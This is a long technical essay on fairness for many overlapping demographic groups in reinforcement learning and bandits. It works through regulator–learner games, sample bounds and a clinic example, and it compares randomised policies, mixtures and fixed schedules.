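### Why one attribute at a time is not enough

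Suppose the designer marks each state with d yes-or-no attributes and defines a group by the attributes its members must have. Each definition either requires or ignores each attribute, so there are 2^d possible groups. With the attributes "woman", "rural" and "low income", the eight groups range from everyone (no requirements) to rural women on low incomes (all three). Twenty attributes give 1,048,576 groups, or 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) if a definition can also require an attribute to be absent.

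*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking one attribute at a time can miss serious harm. In its example, a population divides evenly by race and gender, and a classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people get a positive result, so the classifier passes every check on a single attribute, although no black woman or white man gets one. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. Reward can follow the same pattern. In the earlier division of one unit among 100 people, all four groups on the list received 0.5, but the people in both A and B received nothing.

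A designer cannot protect every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for forming groups in advance, such as taking all combinations of certain attributes.

The number of groups is a bigger problem for computation than for statistics. According to Kearns and colleagues, a sample size proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the averages of all 2^d groups to within ε. But checking the groups one by one takes too long. Kearns and colleagues also prove that finding a mistreated group is equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance, a known problem in learning theory. This problem is hard in the worst case, even when the rules are just combinations of required attributes, but common learning methods often do well on it in practice. A method that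 solves it on a particular dataset can also find the mistreated group there.

### Finding the worst-off group without a list

The regulator in the maximin game needs to know which group is worst off under the learner's policy. Let w(s) be the expected reward that the policy collects in state s, so that w(s) = Σ_a d(s,a) · r(s,a). A group return is then

V^g(π) = Σ_s w(s) · g(s).

The regulator therefore needs only one number for each state, however many groups there are, and a way to find the group whose states' numbers have the smallest sum. Eaton and colleagues assume that the designer has an optimiser that finds this group, which they call an oracle. They also assume that the learner has a standard algorithm that finds a best policy for any single reward.

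The optimiser could be ordinary integer programming software. Suppose the states are neighbourhoods, and the groups are all combinations of required attributes that cover at least 500 people. Let z_i be 1 if the group requires attribute i and 0 otherwise, let y_s be 1 if state s belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and let n_s be the population of s. The worst-off group solves

minimise Σ_s w(s) · y_s, subject to

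y_s ≥ 1 − Σ_i z_i for every state s, with the sum over the attributes that s lacks,

y_s ≤ 1 − z_i for every state s and every attribute i that s lacks,

Σ_s n_s · y_s ≥ 500.

The first two constraints make y_s equal to 1 exactly when s has every required attribute. The third rules out empty and very small groups. With 20 attributes and 1,000 neighbourhoods, the program has 1,020 unknowns, whereas a list could have over a million groups. Such programs can still take very long to solve in bad cases, so the difficulty that Kearns and colleagues identified remains, but in solving the program. Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on being able to run the optimiser efficiently.

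The minimum size also matters because, under raw sums, a larger group never has a lower return than a smaller one inside it. Without a size limit, the regulator would therefore need only the combination that requires all 20 attributes.

### Playing the game in rounds

Eaton and colleagues find a solution by having the two players play repeatedly. In each round, the regulator sets group weights, the learner runs a standard algorithm on the reweighted reward, and the regulator uses the result to adjust the weights. After T rounds, the method outputs a mixture of the T policies, each with probability 1/T, and the average of the T sets of weights.

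The regulator has to remember more than the latest policy. Suppose the clinic's regulator always puts all the weight on whichever district got least in the last round, and breaks ties alphabetically. When the weight is on A, the learner stays in A. Districts B and C then get nothing, so the regulator moves the weight to B, and the learner stays in B. Now A and C get nothing, so the regulator moves the weight back to A. The two players alternate between A and B forever, and the learner never visits C.

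A regulator with low regret avoids this. Regret is the difference between the average payoff over the rounds and the payoff under the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Let U(π, λ) be the payoff when the learner uses policy π and the regulator uses weights λ. The learner wants it high and the regulator wants it low. Suppose the regulator's average regret is at most γ, and the learner's policy in each round is within ε of the best response to that round's weights. Write D for the mixture, λ̄ for the average weights and v* for the value of the game. Then

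min_λ U(D, λ) ≥ (1/T) Σ_t U(π_t, λ_t) − γ

≥ (1/T) Σ_t max_π U(π, λ_t) − ε − γ

≥ max_π U(π, λ̄) − ε − γ

≥ v* − ε − γ.

The first line restates low regret, because the mixture's payoff against any fixed weights is the average payoff of its policies. The second line uses the learner's best responses. The third line holds because a learner that chooses a new policy each round does at least as well as one that keeps the same policy. The last line holds because the learner can always get at least v* against known weights.

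The mixture is therefore within γ + ε of the best achievable payoff, even against the worst possible weights. The argument dates back to 1996 work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, and it holds for any regulator whose regret shrinks with more rounds. The guarantee covers the mixture's average, not each policy, so some policies may fall short while others make up the difference. Eaton and colleagues offer a remedy for this.

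### Adding noise when the states are few

For problems with few enough states to list, Eaton and colleagues' regulator uses a method called follow the perturbed leader. It keeps a running total of the reward observed in each state. At the start of each round, it adds a new random number to every total, the optimiser finds the group with the smallest sum, and the regulator puts all its weight on that group. It then runs one episode of the learner's policy, picks one step at random and adds the reward from that step to the total for the state visited at that step.

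The random numbers make the regulator unpredictable. Suppose there are two districts, the learner takes one step per round, and a step in either district yields 1. A regulator who adds no noise picks the district with the smaller total, the learner sees this and goes there, and the payoff is 1 in every round. The payoff would have averaged 1/2 if the regulator had stuck to one district, so the regret per round never shrinks.

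In this version, the noise protects the regulator only if the learner cannot see the current draw, but the proof above needs the learner to respond well to the current weights. Both conditions can hold if the learner responds to the regulator's weights averaged over many possible draws. In the algorithm as Eaton and colleagues write it, however, the learner receives the one group that the regulator drew.

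Suppose a step at X yields 1 for group 1, a step at Y yields 1 for group 2, and a step at Z yields 0.8 for both groups. Staying at Z gives each group 0.8 per step. But a learner that is given only group 1 goes to X, and one that is given only group 2 goes to Y, so the learner never chooses Z and the worse-off group gets at most 0.5 per step on average. If the learner is instead given a weight of 1/2 for each group, a step at Z is worth 0.8 and a step at X or Y only 0.5, so it chooses Z. Kearns and colleagues' earlier method for classifiers avoids the problem because the learner adds the noise and the other player responds to the whole distribution of the learner's choices. The extra draws require more calls to the optimiser, but no extra reinforcement learning.

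### How many rounds the guarantee needs

Eaton and colleagues prove that the regulator's average regret is at most γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of rounds T is at least the larger of

32 C² |S|⁶ / γ² and (2C² / γ²) · ln(2|G| / δ).

Here |S| is the number of states, |G| is the number of groups, and C is the cap on the sum of the weights in the guaranteed-minimum problem.

The second expression grows slowly with the number of groups, so the method can handle very many of them. For C = 25, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 2^20 groups, it comes to about 2.2 million rounds. Doubling the number of groups adds only about 87,000 rounds.

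The first expression is much larger. With only 10 states, and the same C and γ, it is

32 × 25² × 10⁶ / 0.1² = 2 × 10¹²,

or 2 trillion rounds. The learner has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in each of them. At one round per second, this would take more than 63,000 years.

The sixth power seems to be a mistake in the February 2025 version of the paper. The proof in Eaton and colleagues' appendix starts from a known result that the average regret, before multiplying by C, is at most √(8|S|³) / √T. They need this to be at most γ/(2C). Squaring both sides and solving for T gives

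T ≥ 32 C² |S|³ / γ²,

with a third power instead of a sixth. For 10 states that is 2 billion rounds, or about 63 years at one per second.

γ is only part of the final error, so the designer would need four times as many rounds to bring γ down to 0.05 and leave another 0.05 for the learner. But an error of 0.1 in the payoff allows only a small shortfall, because the payoff multiplies each shortfall by up to 25. In the clinic, let x be the largest shortfall from the minimum, in reward per step. Lowering the minimum by x raises the best possible total by 2.5x, as the last section showed, while the regulator can impose a penalty of 25x. The mixture's payoff is therefore at least 22.5x below the optimum, so an error of at most 0.1 means that x is at most 0.1/22.5, or about 0.004, which is a tenth of the 0.04 minimum that Eaton and colleagues use.

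These figures are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Still, a designer with 10 states has no reason to play the game. Even with thousands of attributes, there are at most 1,023 different groups, one for each non-empty subset of the states, and the linear program can include them all. With a few hundred states, the designer can start the program with a handful of groups, use the optimiser to find the group that is worst off under the solution, add that group's constraint and solve again, repeating until the optimiser finds no group below the minimum.

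### Separator sets for large state spaces

When there are too many states to keep a total for each, Eaton and colleagues' second version adds noise to a small number of chosen states. These states must form a separator set, meaning that for any two different groups, at least one state in the set belongs to only one of them.

Groups defined by combinations of required attributes have a separator set of only d states, one for each attribute. Each state lacks its own attribute but has all the others. A group includes this state exactly when it doesn't require the missing attribute, so knowing which of the d states a group includes is enough to identify every attribute it requires. With three attributes, the separator set is as follows.

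| Group | Rural, low income, not women | Women, low income, not rural | Women, rural, not low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rural residents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People on low incomes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rural women | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Women on low incomes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rural residents on low incomes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rural women on low incomes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so attaching a random number to each of the three states changes the groups' totals by different amounts. In each round, the regulator gives the optimiser a list of the states and rewards it has recorded so far, followed by the d separator states with random values in place of rewards. The optimiser returns the group with the smallest sum over the list.

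The number of rounds that this version needs is of the order of

C² d^(3/2) ln|G| / γ² + (C² / γ²) · ln(|G| / δ).

The number of states no longer appears in the formula. With 20 attributes, 2^20 groups and the same C, γ and δ as before, the formula gives about 79 million, before multiplying by a constant that Eaton and colleagues do not specify. Doubling the number of attributes to 40 increases the number of groups from about a million to about a trillion, but makes the first term less than six times as large, because ln|G| is proportional to d.

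Definitions that require an attribute to be absent need a much larger separator set, which limits the result's generality. The smallest cells have definitions that specify whether each attribute is present or absent, so each cell contains a single combination of attributes. Telling two of these cells apart requires a state from one of them, so the set must include all but one of the 2^d combinations, or 2^d − 1.

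The designer can avoid this problem by treating "woman" and "not a woman" as two separate attributes, which gives 2d attributes in all, and adding imaginary states that no policy can reach, including states marked as both. Every definition is then a combination of required attributes, and 2d imaginary states separate the definitions. The regulator uses these states only to hold the noise, so the clinic never has to visit them. The designer must still keep contradictory definitions off the list, because nobody belongs to those groups.

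Finding the learner's best policy is also harder in a large state space. The guarantee assumes that a standard algorithm gets within ε of the best policy in every round, but Eaton and colleagues note that no efficient method can do this for all large problems, even with a single reward.

### Fictitious play in the clinic

The third version is the simplest, and it works for any list of groups. In each round, the learner finds a best response to the average of all the regulator's past weights, and the regulator finds a best response to the mixture of all the learner's past policies. Neither player adds noise. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and Eaton and colleagues call their version FairFictRL.

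The table shows the first eight rounds of the three-district example under the plain maximin objective. The learner starts by staying in C, which has the highest total, and the regulator by picking A. After that, the learner stays in the district with the highest reweighted reward, and the regulator puts a weight of 1 on the district with the lowest average return. Both break ties alphabetically.

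| Round | Learner stays in | Regulator picks | Rounds so far in A, B, C | Average return of A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 2 | A | A | 1, 0, 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 3 | A | B | 2, 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 4 | A | B | 3, 0, 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 5 | B | B | 3, 1, 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 6 | B | B | 3, 2, 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
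| 7 | B | A | 3, 3, 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | B | A | 3, 4, 1 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

By round 5, for example, the regulator has picked A twice and B twice, so the average weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The reweighted reward is then 0.05 for a step in A and 0.10 for a step in B, so the learner stays in B. B has received nothing under the mixture of the first four policies, so the regulator also picks B.

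After six rounds, the lowest return is 0.55, close to the best possible 0.6. The regulator switches to A in round 7, but four earlier picks of B still dominate the average weights, so the learner stays in B until round 12. By then the lowest return has fallen to 0.28. It recovers to 0.56 after 53 rounds and is 0.53 after 100, when the clinic has spent 48 rounds in A, 27 in B and 25 in C. The swings keep getting longer, but they slowly become smaller because each round counts for less in the average.

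The designer can bound how far the current mixture is from optimal without knowing v*, because the best reweighted return for any choice of weights is an upper limit on v*, as the last section showed. After 100 rounds, the regulator has picked A 59 times, B 20 times and C 21 times. The best reply to these average weights is to stay in C, for a reweighted return of 0.21 × 3.3 = 0.69. So v* lies between 0.53 and 0.69, and the designer can stop when this gap is small enough. After six rounds, the upper limit was 1.47, so the designer could not have known how close that mixture was to optimal.

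Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches an equilibrium in games like this one. Her proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, and in 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan constructed games where fictitious play takes exponentially long to converge if an adversary breaks ties. Eaton and colleagues still use it in their experiment because it is easy to program and needs only one call to each player's optimiser per round. Kearns and colleagues also chose it for their work on classifiers.

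### One experiment on a small graph

The clinic's rewards come from a test problem on a network of nodes. Eaton and colleagues built the network by preferential attachment, a common model of social networks in which each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The learner starts at a random node and at each step stays or moves along a link. Nodes with one or two links form the first group and yield 0.1 per step, the single node with three links yields 0.2, and nodes with more links yield 0.3.

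Without a minimum, the best policy quickly goes to a node with five links and stays there, earning close to 0.3 per step for one group and almost nothing for the other two. Eaton and colleagues then required at least 0.04 per step for every group. The learner used value iteration, which computes the best policy exactly. The regulator ran each policy for 500 episodes to estimate the group returns, then put a weight of 25 on the group furthest below the minimum, or no weight on any group if every group met the minimum.

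All three groups reached 0.04 within a few rounds and stayed there. The learner's visits, which had been concentrated on one node, spread out in the nearly even pattern described earlier. The objective only partly determines this pattern. It fixes how much time each group gets, but all the nodes in a group give the same reward, so spending that group's share at a single node would score just as well.

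Raising the minimum led to the same kind of trade-off with total reward as in the clinic. If we ignore the time spent moving between nodes, the highest possible minimum is also the same as in the clinic, 0.6/11 or about 0.055 per step. The minimum required in the experiment was therefore almost three quarters of the highest that any policy could guarantee, which makes the experiment a fair test of whether fictitious play can solve a small problem quickly.

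The experiment does not test the method on many overlapping groups, which is its main selling point. It uses three groups that do not overlap, because nodes are grouped by their number of links. A regulator can compare three returns without an optimiser. Eaton and colleagues did not try the two versions with noise, which have the stronger guarantees. The learner also finds exact solutions, so the experiment does not show what happens when training gets only roughly close to the best policy.

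A regulator with a million groups would also need more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives an estimate of how much. Each group's reward per step is between 0 and 0.3, so 500 episodes are enough to estimate all three returns to within about 0.02, with 95 per cent confidence. With 2^20 groups, the same 500 episodes only guarantee an error below 0.04, which is as large as the minimum itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of that would take about 49,000 episodes, which is feasible in a simulator but harder if every episode involves real people. Per-member estimates are even less accurate, because dividing by a small group's share of the population magnifies the error. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out that intersectional groups tend to be small.

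Other experiments fill parts of this gap. Kearns and colleagues ran fictitious play on a dataset about crime in American communities, covering every group that a weighted score of 18 protected attributes could define. They used simple regression as the optimiser and found classifiers with useful accuracy and nearly equal false positive rates across these groups. This is better evidence that the search for a mistreated group can work at scale, although a classifier does not affect which people it will see next.

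*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also deals with sequential decisions, but in a much larger state space. It uses the same kind of game in simulated warehouses, with a neural network as the learner. The problem has only four constraints, such as limits on the queues at human and robot workstations, and none concerns a demographic group. None of these studies combines long-term decisions with a very large number of overlapping groups.

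### When each intersection wants something different

Eaton and colleagues' method needs little data per group because all the groups in a state receive the same reward. Once the regulator knows how much reward a policy collects in each state, it can calculate any group's return by addition. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, study a problem where this shortcut is unavailable because people in different groups like different things.

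In their model, users arrive one at a time and may belong to several groups. The platform shows each user a fixed number of items and learns only how that user rates them. This is a bandit problem, in which a choice brings an immediate reward but does not affect what happens next. If tastes differ, a platform that ignores group membership can keep disappointing some users. Suppose two thirds of users like only item 1, one third like only item 2, and the platform shows one item at a time. It satisfies the most users by showing everyone item 1, but this disappoints a third of them however long it learns.

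Ling and Ziani compare three methods that do use group membership. All three rank items by an upper confidence bound, which is an item's average rating so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the platform shows the item more often. The bonus makes the platform try items whose average rating is still uncertain.

The first method learns separately for every exact intersection of groups. It guarantees that regret per user goes to zero for every group and every intersection, but the bound grows with the square root of the number of intersections inside a group. With eight groups and 15 items, the platform may have to track 256 × 15 = 3,840 average ratings, many for combinations that rarely occur.

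The other two methods keep one set of averages for each group and one for the whole population, or 9 × 15 = 135 averages in all. For a user in several groups, one method picks the group whose recommended items look best and shows its whole list. The other chooses item by item, so the list can combine favourites from different groups. Neither has a general guarantee, because a group's average for an item depends on which of its members saw that item. Ling and Ziani construct a case where the regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

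The better approach depends on how the tastes of an intersection relate to those of its groups. Ling and Ziani ran one simulation with eight book clubs from the website Goodreads, giving people in several clubs the average of those clubs' tastes. The method that chooses item by item did best. The method that picks a whole list also beat separate learning when the platform showed one item at a time, but with five items it had fallen behind separate learning on common intersections by the end of 200,000 rounds. In a second simulation, which used board game ratings and set each intersection's tastes from its members' actual ratings, separate learning generally matched or beat the other two methods.

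The book club result follows largely from how Ling and Ziani built the tastes. The tastes in the board game data are more realistic, although the researchers removed games that everyone likes, which favours personal recommendations. Someone who plans to pool data across groups should therefore first check whether the intersections resemble the groups that form them.

Ling and Ziani also pursue a different goal. They compare each group with the best fixed list for that group, not with the other groups, and helping one user takes nothing away from the next. The clinic's operator, by contrast, has to divide 11 steps among everyone, so under the maximin objective a regulator has to weigh the groups against each other.

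The comparison exposes a limit of Eaton and colleagues' method, which can handle exponentially many groups only if they do not require exponentially many different rewards. A designer has to split a state when a treatment helps some of its groups more than others, so with eight attributes, 10 places could become 2,560 states. The tabular guarantee would then need 256³, or about 17 million, times as many rounds, even with the corrected exponent.

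## Choosing the kind of policy to deploy

The methods in the last section produce a mixture of policies, possibly thousands of them, with a guarantee about its average. The designer still has to decide whether to run the mixture, a single policy that randomises its actions, a fixed timetable, or a policy that records what each group has received. All of these can give every group the same expected return but treat people very differently on a particular day.

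### When the best policy is random

With a single reward, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises. In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) use three small examples to show that this and other familiar facts can fail when the aim is to help the worst-off group.

The first example has one state and two actions. Action 1 gives group 1 a reward of 1 and group 2 nothing, and action 2 does the reverse. Always choosing the same action leaves one group with nothing, so the best policy that looks only at the current state chooses each action with probability 1/2. Alternating between the actions would do as well over an even number of steps, but the policy would have to track the step number.

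Policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, cannot reliably find this policy. It repeatedly picks the best action for the current step as if the old policy will make all later choices. Suppose rewards t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, with γ = 0.9, and the old policy always chooses action 1. Later steps are then worth 9 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, so the algorithm picks the action that rewards group 2 now. But the new policy does this at every step, so the next round switches every step back to group 1, and the policies alternate forever.

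In general, if the old policy chooses action 1 with probability q, the new one chooses it with probability p, where

p − 1/2 = −(γ / (1 − γ)) · (q − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. The error shrinks only if γ is below 1/2. With γ = 0.9 it grows ninefold each round, so a policy that starts at 51 per cent goes to 41, then 100, then 0.

The second example adds a compromise, action 3, which gives each group a reward of 2/3. Always choosing action 3 is better than the coin flip, so the maximin policy is no longer random. This policy also shares no action with the best policy for either group alone. Park and colleagues' example showed that a compromise is not always better.

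A designer might explore by letting the groups take turns, running a standard algorithm first for group 1 and then for group 2. Each run would soon stop trying action 3, because another action gives its own group more reward. Together, the two runs would probably collect too little data on action 3, the one action that the maximin policy needs. Exploring with a weight of 1/2 on each group avoids this, because action 3 is then worth 2/3 and the others 1/2.

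### Unequal starts and single actions

In the third example, the system passes through one of two starting states before it reaches the state with two actions. One start gives group 1 an immediate reward of α, and the other gives group 2 the same. After group 1's head start, the maximin policy chooses action 1 with probability

1/2 − α(1 − γ) / (2γ),

or never, if this is negative. With γ = 0.9 and α = 3, the probability is 1/3. Group 1 then gets 3 + 9 × 1/3 = 6, and group 2 gets 9 × 2/3 = 6. After group 2's head start the probabilities are reversed, so the right policy for the same state depends on where the episode began.

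The policy needs no other memory. Cousins and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Umer Siddique, Paul Weng and Matthieu Zimmer that, for any given start, some random policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. (In episodes of fixed length, the state has to include the step number.)

The dependence on the start disappears if the designer averages over starts, as the group return does. If both starts are equally likely, a coin flip at every step gives each group 6 on average, and no policy can give the worst-off group more. But from either start, the group with the head start can expect 7.5 and the other only 4.5. A designer who cares about this gap has to apply the objective to each start separately.

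An auditor who sees the system choose action 2 cannot tell whether it is acting fairly, because a policy that always favours group 2 would make the same choice. The auditor also needs to know the action probabilities and the starting state. For this reason, Cousins and colleagues argue that counting mistaken actions, a common way to measure learning, does not work here. Replanning at every step is also risky. A system that treats its present state as a new start ignores the head start one group had and chooses either action with equal probability. If it keeps using the original start indefinitely, it continues to compensate for that advantage after it should have stopped mattering.

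They solve this by judging whole policies. At each step the learner either explores or commits to a complete policy, which must be close to optimal from the current state. Their algorithm, E4, tries every action in a new state equally often until it has enough data, so it does not miss a compromise between groups. The bound on the number of exploratory steps is polynomial in the number of states and logarithmic in the number of groups. The bound holds for minimum and Gini welfare but not for Nash welfare, which can change too sharply when a group's return is near zero. It also does not limit how badly a group may fare during exploration, which matters if the system learns on real patients.

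### Three ways to run the clinic's solution

The maximin solution to the three-district example gives an expected 6 steps to district A, 3 to B and 2 to C. The operator can achieve this by drawing one district for the whole episode with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, by drawing again before each step with the same probabilities, or by following a fixed schedule.

| How the operator runs it | Expected return of each district | Episodes in which some district gets nothing | Average of the lowest return in each episode |
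|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per episode | 0.6 | All | 0 |
| A new draw at every step | 0.6 | 14% | 0.32 |
| Fixed schedule of 6, 3 and 2 steps | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |

The maximin objective ranks the three equally. Drawing at every step spreads the clinic's time more evenly than a single draw, but only 8 per cent of episodes give the districts exactly 6, 3 and 2 steps. District C is the most at risk of being missed, as the clinic never visits it in 11 per cent of episodes.

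How much this matters depends on the length of an episode. If an episode is a day and the operator draws one district each morning, the chance that C gets no visit in 30 days is (9/11)^30, or about 0.2 per cent. If an episode is a year, C's residents could easily wait five years. The average is also of little help to residents if different people need care in each episode.

A fixed schedule is the better choice for a clinic because it gives the same averages as a random policy without relying on chance. Randomness is useful elsewhere, for instance in a patrol that an intruder could otherwise learn to avoid. The schedule works well here because the step counts are whole numbers and the clinic always arrives where the operator sends it.

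### Turning a mixture into one policy

A designer who does not want to store thousands of policies can replace a mixture with a single randomised policy. If the mixture draws policy k with probability q_k, and that policy has occupancy d_k, then the mixture's occupancy is

d(s,a) = Σ_k q_k · d_k(s,a).

Dividing this by each state's total at every step, as before, gives one policy with the same occupancy and so the same group returns.

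This gives more weight to the action probabilities of policies that visit the state more often. Suppose a mixture draws one of two policies with equal probability. One reaches a junction in 90 per cent of episodes and turns left, and the other reaches it in 10 per cent and turns right. The single policy must turn left with probability 0.9, whereas a simple average would give 0.5.

Converting a mixture into a single policy preserves each group's average reward, but it may not reduce how much a group's reward in an episode depends on chance. In Cousins and colleagues' two-action example, an equal mixture of "always action 1" and "always action 2" converts to a coin flip at every step, so both groups usually get something in each episode. In the clinic example, the conversion changes nothing. The state is the clinic's current district, and the only policy in the mixture that is ever in A is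 the one that stays there, so the converted policy also stays in A whenever it is there. The same is true of B and C. The converted policy still draws the starting district at random, so two districts still get nothing in each episode.

### Violations that cancel out

Eaton and colleagues call their remedy for mixtures whose members fall short of the guaranteed minimums a "simple fix". Let V^g(D) be group g's expected return under mixture D, which is the average over its members. The original constraint is α − V^g(D) ≤ 0. They replace it with

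max{α − V^g(D), 0} ≤ 0,

so that a surplus can no longer offset a shortfall.

Eaton and colleagues note that the new constraint allows the same mixtures as the old one. This is because the positive part of a number is at most zero exactly when the number itself is. Surpluses and shortfalls still cancel, because the new constraint averages over the members before taking the positive part.

The clinic is an example. With a minimum of 0.44, the highest total reward comes from an expected 4.4 steps in A, 2.2 in B and 4.4 in C. A mixture can achieve this by choosing A, B or C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and staying there for the whole episode. The table gives each district's shortfall from the minimum, with surpluses as negative numbers.

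| District | Stay in A | Stay in B | Stay in C | Average shortfall | Positive part of the average | Average of the positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.44 | −1.76 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.44 | −2.86 | −0.88 | 0 | 0.26 |

Every policy in the mixture leaves two districts far short, but the mixture passes Eaton and colleagues' test with no violation. The last column shows the problem because it takes the positive part for each policy before averaging. It also distinguishes this mixture from a better one with the same group returns, which follows a 5-2-4, 4-3-4 or 4-2-5 timetable with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the better mixture, no district ever falls more than 0.04 short, and the averages of the positive parts are only 0.02, 0.03 and 0.

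The fix changes the penalty so that the learner no longer earns credit for lifting a group further above its minimum. But the learner's reward is now r(s,a) minus a penalty based on the mixture's estimated shortfalls, and that penalty is the same for every state and action. If the penalty stays fixed while the learner trains, the best response is to maximise total reward by staying in C. If the penalty changes with the learner's policy, the reward is no longer an ordinary one that a standard algorithm can maximise.

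Suppose the designer instead requires, for every group,

Σ_k q_k · max{α − V^g(π_k), 0} ≤ 0.

No term can be negative, so every policy the mixture might draw must meet every minimum. This rules out the mixture in the table but does not lower the highest possible total reward, because any mixture that meets the minimums on average can be converted into one randomised policy that also meets them. But it makes the learner's problem harder. Reweighting no longer reduces the problem to standard reinforcement learning, because a policy's shortfall depends on its whole expected return and is not a sum of rewards for single steps. The added difficulty hardly matters for a small problem, because the linear program already returns a single policy.

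Even under this stricter constraint, a policy can leave two districts with nothing in every episode. A policy that picks its starting district with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and then stays there is still a single policy, and its expected returns of 0.44, 0.44 and 1.32 meet every minimum. To rule out such policies, the designer has to measure the shortfall in each episode.

Eaton and colleagues also suggest testing the mixture's members and returning the best one. This fails in the clinic's run of fictitious play because every member stays in one district. They cite a 2024 method by Adrian Müller and others that avoids cancellation because its latest policy converges, not just its average. But the method has to list every constraint, so it cannot handle a million groups.

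### Fair on average or fair in every episode

Let G be the list of returns that the groups receive in one episode, and let W be a measure of fairness, such as the minimum. The designer can maximise the fairness of expected returns, W(E[G]), as the maximin objective does, or the expected fairness of returns, E[W(G)]. Zhang and Shah suggested the latter for assembly lines, with the minimum as W.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for maximising expected fairness rather than the fairness of expected returns. In their example, one policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives them (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), with ε small. They measure fairness by Nash welfare, but the minimum gives the same result. On the fairness of expected returns, the first policy scores 0.5 and narrowly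 wins, although one of the users gets nothing in every run. On expected fairness, it scores 0 and the second scores 0.5 − ε.

By Jensen's inequality, expected fairness never exceeds the fairness of expected returns for any concave measure, including the minimum discussed earlier. A policy with an expected minimum of 0.4 therefore gives every group at least 0.4 on average.

Expected fairness has drawbacks. If the steady policy gave each user only 0.3, it would still beat the lottery on this measure, even though the lottery gives both users 0.5 on average. Expected fairness also works badly when the system cannot divide what it hands out. With one dose of a drug and two patients, someone always goes without, so the expected minimum is 0 for every policy, and tossing a coin scores no better than always choosing the same patient. The coin toss scores higher on the fairness of expected returns,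 which seems clearly right.

The choice should therefore depend on whether people can be compensated within an episode and whether the same people return for the next. A designer can also use both criteria, for example by choosing the policy with the highest expected minimum among those that are maximin on average. In the clinic, this rule selects the 6-3-2 schedule.

### Keeping a record of past rewards

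Fairness in every episode generally requires a record of what each group has already received. Fan and colleagues show this with an example that also works for the minimum. A charity supplies one of ten villages at random, and a clinic can then supply any nine. A policy with a record skips the village the charity supplied, so every village gets one delivery. Without a record, the clinic skips the right village only one time in ten, and otherwise one village gets nothing. The expected minimum is therefore 1 with a record and 0.1 without one. The record doesn't change the minimum of the expected returns, because skipping a village at random already gives each village one delivery on average.

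The operator can follow the 6-3-2 schedule with only a clock, because nothing unexpected happens. If floods sometimes forced the clinic to turn back, the operator would need to know which district had missed a visit.

Keeping records makes the problem much larger. An 11-step episode in the clinic has 364 possible combinations of steps already spent in districts A, B and C, and with ten districts it would have 352,716. The number of overlapping groups matters less, because the reward collected in each district is enough to calculate every group's return.

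The problem can also be hard in principle. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximating the highest expected Nash welfare arbitrarily well is computationally intractable, although the Nash welfare of expected returns is easy to maximise in a small problem. Maximising the expected minimum is similarly hard. Suppose a system hands out items one at a time to two groups that agree on what each item is worth. The lower return can reach half the total only if the items divide into two piles of equal value, and deciding whether they do is a classic hard problem. If policies are judged by expected returns instead, the system can simply toss a coin for each item, which gives each group half the total in expectation.

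Fan and colleagues' practical algorithm learns to estimate each user's future returns after each action. It adds these estimates to the returns so far and picks the action whose totals give the highest Nash welfare. The estimates converge, but nothing guarantees that the resulting policy is optimal. In two simulations, the algorithm had a higher average Nash welfare than the best fixed weights or a version that used the same estimates but ignored past returns. It also beat a method that switched at regular intervals between the best policies for each user. In a taxi simulation the switching method came close, because taking turns within an episode, much like the clinic's schedule, is nearly the best plan there.

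Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, include the rewards each user has received so far in the state. In their example, two users have received 10 and 0. One action adds 0 and 10, for final returns of 10 and 10. Another adds 5 and 5, for final returns of 15 and 5. The second action seems fairer if only future rewards are considered, but the first gives both users the same final return.

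They also claim to show that memory and randomness improve fairness, but their propositions prove only that the best policies with these features are at least as good as the best without them. That would be true even if the features never helped, because a policy can ignore its memory or choose one action with probability 1. Their formal objective is the fairness of expected returns, and the 2020 result shows that some random policy without memory is already optimal for it. Memory can improve this objective only if the designer rules out random policies.

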